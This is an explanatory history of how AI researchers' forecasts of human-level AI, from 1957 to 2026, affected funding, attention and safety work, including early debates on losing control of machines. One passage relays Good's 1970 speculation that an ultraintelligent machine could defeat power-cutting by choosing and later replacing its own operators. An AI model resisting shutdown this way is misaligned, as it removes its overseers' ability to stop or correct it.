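# How AI leaders' capability forecasts shaped safety priorities, from the 1960s to 2026

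## What a capability forecast is and how it can steer safety work

Since the late 1950s, leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have announced when they expected machines to match or surpass people, and several have paired their forecasts with warnings. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, according to Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, in a statement quoted by the philosopher Toby Ord in *Broad Timelines* (2026).

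This history raises the questions of whether confident predictions of when powerful AI would arrive determined which dangers people worked on, and whether missed dates made people take the accompanying warnings less seriously. Neither has an obvious answer. A prediction may have drawn funding to work on a danger, or the same impressive machine may have prompted both the prediction and the funding.

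### Four claims in one statement

A capability forecast is a public statement that AI will be able to do a specific thing by a specific time. Forecasts usually come with other claims. Suppose the head of an AI lab tells a legislative committee that by 2030 AI systems will do all the work of the lab's researchers, that such systems could escape human control, and that the government should therefore require a license to train them. This testimony contains four claims that the committee may hear as one: what AI will do, when, how dangerous that will be, and what people should do about it.

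Any of the four can be wrong even if the others are right. If a machine forecast for 2030 arrives in 2034, only the date was wrong. The machine may also arrive on time but prove easy to control, or the speaker may be right about everything except the remedy, and licensing may only slow down the more careful laboratories. A missed date does not test the danger claim, which concerns machines that do not exist yet, but it does count against the speaker's judgement. How much this should weaken a warning depends on how much the warning relies on the speaker's sense of how fast the field is moving. A plea for emergency measures this year relies on it heavily, while an argument about how a very capable system would behave once built relies on it little.

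In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) similarly separated dated predictions from scenarios (if these conditions hold, this will follow), plans (if someone does this, it will work) and general statements about problems that AI will raise. The distinction affected their verdicts. They found expert judgement about dates to be poor, but they rated Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend toward certain dangerous behaviours as a good warning of what could happen, though much weaker as an account of what must happen.

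Most of the warnings concern alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop the systems. The capabilities being forecast go by several names. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as people; companies usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and surveys call it high-level machine intelligence. Superintelligence greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Muehlhauser notes that the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine". Open Philanthropy preferred a term based on effects, "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

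People who use the same word may be forecasting different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish a capability's first existence, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Wording alone can also change a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor", although the two descriptions could easily be taken to mean the same thing.

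### Median dates, small chances and scenarios

A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. It is often a median date, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Medians also change over time. Sarma and colleagues note that the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, from 2060 to 2047.

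A single date leaves out most of what a careful forecaster believes. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who has published a full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of such AI arriving by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80 percent runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, because a long tail of later years follows the peak. His forecast could fairly be reported as "2028", "2030" or "possibly not before 2050". Ord adds that academics may hope listeners will take a named year as a median, but most listeners take it as the date after which they can complain if the prediction hasn't come true.

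How much a missed date counts against a forecaster depends on what the forecast claimed. A flat prediction that something will happen by 2030 is false if it hasn't happened by the end of that year. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening, so one missed median is almost no evidence of poor forecasting, and only a run of them counts against the forecaster. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives medians for five unrelated milestones has a 1 in 32 chance of seeing all five dates pass before the milestones are reached. AI milestones are rarely unrelated, since one slow decade delays them all, so even a run of misses is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

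A forecast of a 10 percent chance is even harder to prove wrong. If a forecaster says 10 percent, a sceptic says 1 percent and the event does not happen, the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1 (99 percent against 90). If the event does happen, the result favours the forecaster by a factor of ten. Critics of a small-chance forecast therefore have to attack its reasoning, because the outcome will rarely discredit it.

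A scenario fails when its conditions hold but the outcome does not follow, or when one of its steps turns out to be impossible. Any year attached to it may be only an illustration, which readers do not always notice. Ord expected this misreading to hurt *AI 2027*, because so many media outlets had reported it as a precise prediction.

### Money, attention and the choice of problem

A forecast can change safety work by redirecting resources such as money, staff and computing power ("compute"), by shifting public and official attention, or by changing which problems researchers choose. Gan (2026) recalls in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Such a pledge makes sense only if superintelligence might be near enough to prepare for, but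 it does not show how much compute a safety team actually receives.

Even an uncertain forecast can have this effect. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that scenarios in which AI comes soon may deserve more work than they get, even though they are relatively unlikely, because there will be no time to address them later, whereas work on late arrival can be left to later workers. A funder who accepts this argument may spend heavily on a danger that will, in their view, probably not arrive soon, and an outsider who sees only the spending may wrongly conclude that the funder expects AI soon.

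Some of the more direct evidence that forecasts steer attention comes from wargames that RAND ran in 2024. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had. Advisers in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, so the games show that assumed dates can change what people recommend, but leave open whether ministers act on it. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems are worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, whereas aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if it comes soon.

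The influence of forecasts on safety work is best documented in the choice of research problems, because researchers tend to state their assumptions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the arrival date of highly capable AI as uncertain. It also assumes that such AI will come from present methods, and examines the evidence for this up to 2030. From these assumptions it derives an "anytime" approach, which favors safety measures that a developer could put in place at any point. One result is a focus on amplified oversight, which means helping people judge whether an AI system's action is good or bad even when the system is more capable than they are. The paper acknowledges that many of its plans will no longer be appropriate if a new approach to AI displaces the present one.

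Scenarios can shape research in the same way, even among people who doubt their dates. Gan's paper presents an economic model of how a laboratory should divide its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Its baseline numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that baseline, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of coders to outperforming top experts. The model does not require those months to fall in a particular year.

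### A worked example

A funder's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive affects how much it should value different safety projects. A funder might be choosing between a training programme for safety researchers that produces results after six years and a set of tests on current AI models that produces results after six months. If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI will arrive within six years, and that work which matures after the arrival is worth nothing, the training programme loses half its expected value, while the tests lose value only if powerful AI arrives within six months.

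The loss on the tests depends on how the odds spread over the six years. If the chance of arrival is the same in every year that AI has not yet come, a project keeps a share $2^{-t/m}$ of its value, where $t$ is the number of years until it pays off and $m$ the number of years until the median date. The tests keep 94 percent. Now let the training programme be the better project by half, if AI is left out of account:

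| Project | Value with no AI deadline | Median date 6 years away | Median date 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Tests of current models | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The funder should pay for the tests under the nearer median and for the training under the later one, even though neither project has changed. The assumptions understate the value of the training programme, since trained people do not become useless on the day powerful AI arrives. They also overstate the value of the tests, whose results become outdated as new models replace old ones.

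Ord made the same calculation for writing a book and found a smaller effect. In Forethought's edition of *Broad Timelines*, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving in that time, so the project keeps 80 percent of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

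*Timelines to what?* (2026) shows that dates are only one input to a decision. The post, which draws on an internal survey at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), considers whether to take a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40 percent more effective in policy work. With a median date of late 2033, the options tie exactly, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effect. When the author replaces the median with a spread of dates, the degree becomes slightly better. Its advantage grows when the author considers the timing of the most important decisions about AI, since many will come after the first powerful systems. The author then gives work before 2029 three times the weight of work in 2029 to 2036, on the grounds that fewer people are doing it and its targets are easier to see. With that weighting, skipping the degree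 is better, though the author admits that these multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong".

Much of the current disagreement is about that last step, so people with much the same forecast can back opposite projects. A reply to *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong accepted that the odds spread over many years but still held that most people should focus on early arrival. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if AI does not automate its own research until 2045, people who work on safety will have had 20 more years to understand the problem and gather resources, though perhaps few good ways left to spend them.

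### What counts as evidence of influence

A match between a forecast and a spending decision does little to prove that the forecast influenced the decision. Good evidence is a funder, an official or a laboratory citing the forecast as a reason for the decision, preferably in a document from the time. Muehlhauser's study partly meets this standard. He wrote it to inform Open Philanthropy's investigation of risks from advanced AI, particularly its thinking about timelines, so the funder plainly took forecasts into account. The study does not show whether a different forecast date would have redirected any particular grant. Spending that would make sense on any timeline, such as building government expertise, is weak evidence of a forecast's influence, even when the forecast appears in the press release.

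A forecast did not necessarily cause the decisions that followed it. One example is the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations. The histories that Muehlhauser compared disagree on when funding fell. Some put the start near 1973, when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA cut its AI funding and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support at all but two universities. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also point to a 1966 report that found no prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and to a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks. Nils Nilsson mentions an American law that pushed DARPA toward mission-oriented work, and he dates a boom in AI from about 1975. Disappointment with the forecasts of AI's founders may have contributed to the winter, but the order of events cannot establish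 how much.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. Sarma and colleagues describe a loop in which optimistic forecasts attract funds and talent, which may then speed up the predicted development. They compare this to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that every chipmaker felt obliged to meet.

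Eight episodes between 1957 and 2026 are well enough documented to examine on these terms, with the same questions for each:

- What did the leader forecast, for what date, and with what odds?
- Which warning came with the forecast, and did it depend on the date?
- What money, staff or attention moved, and did anyone cite the forecast as the reason?
- What had happened by the date, to the capability and, separately, to the danger?
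- How did the warning stand afterwards among the people who could act on it?

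## The founders' forecasts, 1957 to 1973

Simon's chess prediction was one of four that he made in a 1957 lecture on operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations make decisions. He had written the lecture with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first programs that could prove theorems. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, reprints long extracts. Within ten years, Simon expected that:

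- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Until then, computers had mostly handled problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, such as scheduling a factory. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has no such numbers or procedure to work from. Simon argued that computers were starting to handle this sort of problem too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking out promising options instead of trying them all. One program had learned to tell two written characters apart, another played a fair game of checkers, and the program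 he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw found proofs in logic. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, that Simon still thought his forecast was justified, seven years after making it and with three years to go. Burck also noted that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a full match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, thirty years after the date Simon had forecast.

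The founders' confidence was more reasonable than it now looks. In *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), a post about the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, Armstrong points out that computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do. Nobody had much reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Many of the founders also believed that chess was the core of human thought, and that a machine that mastered it would have mastered nearly everything. But Armstrong does find one reason for doubt that they had at the time. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected to reproduce intelligence on it was assuming that most of the brain's activity was wasted.

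### "Any work that a man can do"

In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote it usually leave out the surrounding sentences, which are about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it.

Suppose a machine can process 50 invoices or make 3 house calls in a day, while a person can process 5 invoices or make 2 house calls. The machine is better at both, but it gives up about 17 invoices for each house call, while the person gives up only 2.5. As long as machines are scarce, it is more productive to leave the house calls to people. Simon expected people to keep their largest advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some services where meeting face to face matters.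 Comparative advantage determines who will do which work, but it does not guarantee that the work left to people will pay well.

Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI at all. That reading seems too generous, because comparative advantage softens the claim about jobs but not the claim about technology, which Simon repeated elsewhere. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), quotes him as saying in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". Simon expected computers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade, after which more people would work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer as scientists and executives.

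Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer about dates. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of his generation. He died in 2016, before any had done so. In 1964 he told Fortune that computers would in many ways be smarter than people in thirty years. He said a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, and might never come if they loafed. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Phrases like "in many ways" and "substantially" make these forecasts hard to score, though on any ordinary reading the 1967 one failed.

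I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, gave ranges and odds, which makes him easier to check. He also changed his dates in print:

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989, if it came within a century |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
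| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's 1962 guess included a price that works out to $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would be mostly a matter of expense, and getting from a baby to Isaac Newton would take only a little more. Between 1962 and 1970, he moved his central date 16 years later, or two years for each year that passed.

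### The disputed quotation in Life

Minsky may never have made the boldest forecast that writers attribute to him. In a November 1970 Life magazine profile of Shakey, a mobile robot, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months and soon afterwards have "incalculable" powers. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this timetable a little wishful and said they would need 15 years.

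Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted report that Minsky immediately denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said that at the time he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that building an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. He may have misremembered, since the earliest printed record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981.

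The article is hard to trust. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that it described demonstrations that never took place and that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. These problems don't prove that the Minsky quotation is false, but it is much bolder than anything Minsky is known to have written in the 1960s, and he disowned it, so it should not count as one of his forecasts.

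### Doubters inside the field

Some researchers were less optimistic. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran the Pentagon's main computing research programme, cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer that would be very hard to invent.

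At the same meeting, McCarthy told John Pierce, research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's cautious picture of computers was "almost completely false". Minsky bet that existing computers could read print faster than a person if properly programmed. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" and remained unconvinced.

Muehlhauser, who studied this history decades later to help a funder judge its own AI timelines, suspects that a few hours with Simon and Minsky might well have convinced someone of their forecasts. He thinks a week of careful reading would probably have led the same person to Shannon's view. Most early AI papers give no dates, so the surviving forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

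### Jobs reach the White House

In 1964, Burck described three public fears of computers. Columnists and commentators worried about mass unemployment. Others feared that computers would become so intelligent that humans would hold an inferior place in the world, or that people would hand moral and social decisions to machines that did not understand them. Only unemployment became the subject of a presidential commission.

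People worried about machines taking jobs before the AI founders made their forecasts. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that competition with automatic machines would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". Mattick (1962) quoted this warning in an essay on automation and unemployment, and observed that the concern was by then widespread. President Kennedy had called finding work for people the major domestic challenge of the decade. Official unemployment stayed at 5 percent or above from 1957 to 1965.

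In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of economists, publishers and activists, sent President Johnson a memorandum on three revolutions, in automation, weapons and human rights. The committee also sent it to the leaders of both parties in Congress and to the Secretary of Labor, and a White House lawyer replied promptly. The committee used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, and argued that it would displace workers and leave them dependent on meagre public relief. One critic, in Modern Age, dismissed the thesis as a fantasy but conceded that it was plausible enough to change many people's thinking.

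Johnson then set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported in 1966. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the New York Times took the commission seriously enough to print the names of all its members.

AI researchers' forecasts seem to have played little part in any of this. The voices of alarm that both sides named were writers on society and economics, such as Donald Michael, Robert Theobald, Ben Seligman and Robert Heilbroner. Michael made his own prediction that within ten to twenty years cybernation would disrupt the whole labour market, "from executives to menials". The record of the 1964 Senate hearings on the proposed commission, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, lists letters from economists at Yale and elsewhere, the automation consultant John Diebold, the president of the machinists' union and the chairman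 of an aircraft maker, none of them an AI researcher. Someone on the committee or the commission may have had Simon's twenty-year forecast in mind, but a link between that forecast and the commission remains unproven.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon himself argued against the alarm over automation. He pointed out that after half a century of rapid technical change, unemployment was below 4 percent and falling, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have work. Fear of automation, he wrote, "consumes worrying capacity that should be saved for real problems", among which he listed population, poverty and the bomb. In *The Automation Bogy*, a reply to Seligman published in Dissent, he complained that "criers of alarm" had tried to get automation a place near the top of the agenda. Simon thus made a very bold capability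 forecast but openly tried to lower the priority of the risk that most people connected with it.

Simon expected machines to be able to do any human job by about 1980, but he also expected the economy to carry on much as before. He projected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, doubling every twenty years. That is growth of about 3.5 percent a year, not far above the 3 percent by which American output per hour had been rising since the war.

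An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books checked the committee's claims against the available data. If automation were transforming industry, output per hour should have been rising quickly, but in manufacturing it had grown by only 2.5 percent a year since the war. A survey of ten federal agencies, among the heaviest users of computers, found that computers had displaced 1,628 of 1,325,000 employees in three years. At most 2 percent of those displaced, about 30 people, lost their jobs. The essay attributed unemployment to weak demand and called for more government spending on housing, transport and schools.

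These figures refute the claim that computers were already destroying jobs on a large scale in the early 1960s. They are weaker evidence about Michael's forecast for the next ten to twenty years, and they don't show what would happen in an economy where machines can do any work that people can.

### Wiener and Good on losing control

The warning about control was not based on such numbers. Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, gave the first detailed account of how control might fail, using machines that already existed.

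Wiener began with programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. It improved by changing how much weight it gave to different features of the board, so its designer no longer had a useful understanding of how it chose its moves. People might eventually understand those moves, but too late to matter, because the machine acts much faster than people can think.

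Wiener therefore argued that an off switch is not enough, because people can prevent a disaster only if they also know that something is going wrong. He compared people without that information to a patient with sound muscles who falls over because he has lost the sense of where his limbs are. If a fast machine leaves no time for correction, its purpose has to be right from the start. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival, if the rules for scoring victory were badly chosen.

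Wiener set no date for his warning. He mentioned that friends of his expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction himself because he was not a chess expert. Without a date, the warning could not be proved wrong by a missed deadline, and it gave nobody a reason to act by a particular time.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in Science that September. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, a page on the website Today in Science History, quotes the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

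Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions accepts much of Wiener's argument. The owner of the bottle factory intended to make bottles, and a consequence of his own instruction ruins him without the machine needing a will of its own. Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly over whether programmers can foresee such consequences in time, and Samuel was optimistic that they can. He told Burck in 1964 that machines would one day program one another and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require people to understand more than the machines did. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He put the odds of building a reasonable copy of the brain on a par with those of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

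Good was the only founder who paired a forecast with a warning. In the 1959 report where he first forecast a date, he wrote that machines designing better machines might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes this passage.

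Good's best-known statement of the idea is his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Gizmodo calls its argument a simple and elegant proof, and says discussions of AI rarely leave it out. Good argued that a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, because designing machines is intellectual work. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the paper often drop that condition. Good still wanted the machine built, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building it early.

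By 1970, I. J. Good was arguing that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for that purpose. He also wrote that cutting the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

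No such association appears in Muehlhauser's timeline. Its entries for the next two decades are essays, books and a novel, and the first organised forum it mentions is a mailing list started in 1991. The timeline is incomplete and tracks ideas, not budgets, so it could have missed a small grant. Still, the response differed sharply from the response to unemployment. Wiener did not get a research programme or an official inquiry, although he had a platform and press coverage. His article began as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper headline of the time, "Machines That Think Held Evil".

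The most likely reason for the difference is that unemployment already had victims, statistics, trade unions and a government department, while the evidence for loss of control was a checkers program. The part of Wiener's warning that applied to existing machines received somewhat more attention. In 1962 David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler argued in Science that people would let computers make decisions that needed human judgement, and that military systems might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck, who found their case one-sided, reported that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

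### The retreat from the dates

Criticism of the forecasts began well before their target dates. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, where Newell and Simon had both worked. He described a pattern in AI research of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He expected the pattern to continue because the programs of the day followed explicit rules, whereas people use context to interpret ambiguous sentences and recognise objects by processes they are not aware of.

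Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2* (2013) judges that Dreyfus was right about the programs of the 1960s, and largely for the right reasons. Dreyfus went too far when he suggested that digital computers might be near their limit, since they later did much of what he thought they could not do. Armstrong adds that readers in 1965 had few good reasons to believe an outsider over the experts.

AI experts reacted badly to Dreyfus's critique. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, partly to defend Simon, and headed one section "Did Simon Hide the Unexpected Difficulties?" By then the ten-year predictions had become evidence in a dispute about the field's honesty as well as what machines could do. Dreyfus was not responding to Wiener or Good, but if he was right, their warnings were not urgent.

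Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a panel to review its progress, and the panel's 1966 report was so damning that American support for such projects ended.

In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran Britain's leading AI laboratory at Edinburgh, had the results of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Twenty-seven percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent in more than 50 years. The last group was right, since no such machine existed by 2022. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Muehlhauser's account of the poll covers only these forecasts, but Michie's 1973 article also reports answers to a question about the risk that intelligent machines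 would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. If the sample was representative, concern about this risk was common among researchers even as their timelines lengthened.

Haigh writes that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned James Lighthill's 1973 report specifically to justify withdrawing funding from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill, an applied mathematician, approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he objected to the claim that the two belonged together in a general science of machine intelligence. Haigh cites the historian Jon Agar's view that researchers had invited this attack by blurring the distinction between particular techniques and general intelligence in order to promise more, which allowed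 a critic to hurt them by restoring it.

In the United States, the change at DARPA (originally ARPA) had another cause. The agency had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or fixed deliverables. In 1973 Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military use, out of Vietnam-era concern about military influence over universities. The restriction would have hurt AI laboratories even if all of Simon's predictions had come true.

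Historians disagree about how deep the cuts went. Histories usually describe an AI winter from 1974 to 1980. Haigh denies that it happened, citing membership figures for SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers at the time. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books also rose steadily through the 1970s.

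However, a field can gain thousands of members while its largest laboratories lose grants, and Haigh allows that the famous laboratories may have suffered. He adds that people from those laboratories went on to write the memoirs, which would explain why the winter is remembered as so significant. In a follow-up column in Communications of the ACM, he dates the real winter to the collapse of a later boom in the 1980s. This evidence suggests that a few elite centres struggled in the early 1970s, for reasons only partly connected with missed forecasts.

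### What became of the warnings

The forecasts did lose credibility. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term, and that many had learned caution from the failures. But researchers began neglecting the warning about control earlier, at the height of the optimism, before any forecast date had been missed. Samuel dismissed Wiener's argument in 1960. Shannon, asked in 1963 what people would do if machines got smarter and started to take over, answered that "this bridge is a long way in the future", if people ever had to cross it at all. Simon's earliest deadline was 1967, and Good's central dates were a decade after that.

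No one had refuted Wiener's warning. Samuel never showed that a programmer can foresee what a learning machine will do, and Shannon disputed only the warning's urgency. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which survives in a computer file from March 1981, Samuel (1981) praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. So the two sides were no closer after twenty years.

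Later disappointment may well have helped keep the subject off the agenda, but showing this would require a document in which an official or funder gave the missed forecast dates as the reason. The jobs warning, by contrast, led to an inquiry, but falling unemployment then contradicted the warning's most immediate claim.

Good's deadline, 1980, passed without the thorough discussion of safeguards he had hoped for. In 1982 he was still working on the problem largely alone. He wrote that philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, and that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers.

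## Expert systems and military computing in the 1980s

During AI's second boom, in the early 1980s, researchers and companies made a more modest promise than Simon's. They offered expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems in a narrow field. To build one, a programmer might interview a doctor, write down the doctor's rules of thumb, and have the computer work through them for each new patient. A program called R1 used such rules to configure customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

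Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about useful programs of this kind, not human-level AI. The collection of forecasts he used has only three about human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated from trends in computer power, and their forecasts had little to do with expert systems.

Good had worried about what would happen if his forecast came true, while the critics of the 1980s worried that officials would believe false forecasts and trust machines with decisions the machines could not make.

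### Japan's project and the American response

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to a wide American audience in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They stressed the danger that the United States would lose its lead in computing and called for a national effort to prevent it.

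American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. In the United States, promoters of a new military programme used the Japanese threat to win extra money from Congress, according to *ARPA and SCI*, the essayist Gwern's review of the programme's history. Even then, many people doubted that the Japanese project would get far. The link between forecast and spending is clearer here than for the founders, but the money went to building AI faster.

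DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out the American programme, which was to cost about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in 1984. The agency illustrated the need for it with a story about a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. Enemy pilots approached in groups of four and then split off in four directions, and the radar jittered around the midpoint until it lost them all. The remedy was logically simple, but programmers at home needed several days to write it, test it and get it to the field. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot, and it chose three projects to drive the research:

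| Project | What the machine would do | Rules DARPA thought it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle, for the Army | Drive itself up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km an hour, and report what it found | About 6,500 |
| Pilot's associate, for the Air Force | Talk with a combat pilot, take over routine chores and notice faults early | Several thousand just to monitor the basic flight systems |
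| Battle management system, for the Navy | Infer the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and write orders for the one the commander chose | About 20,000 |

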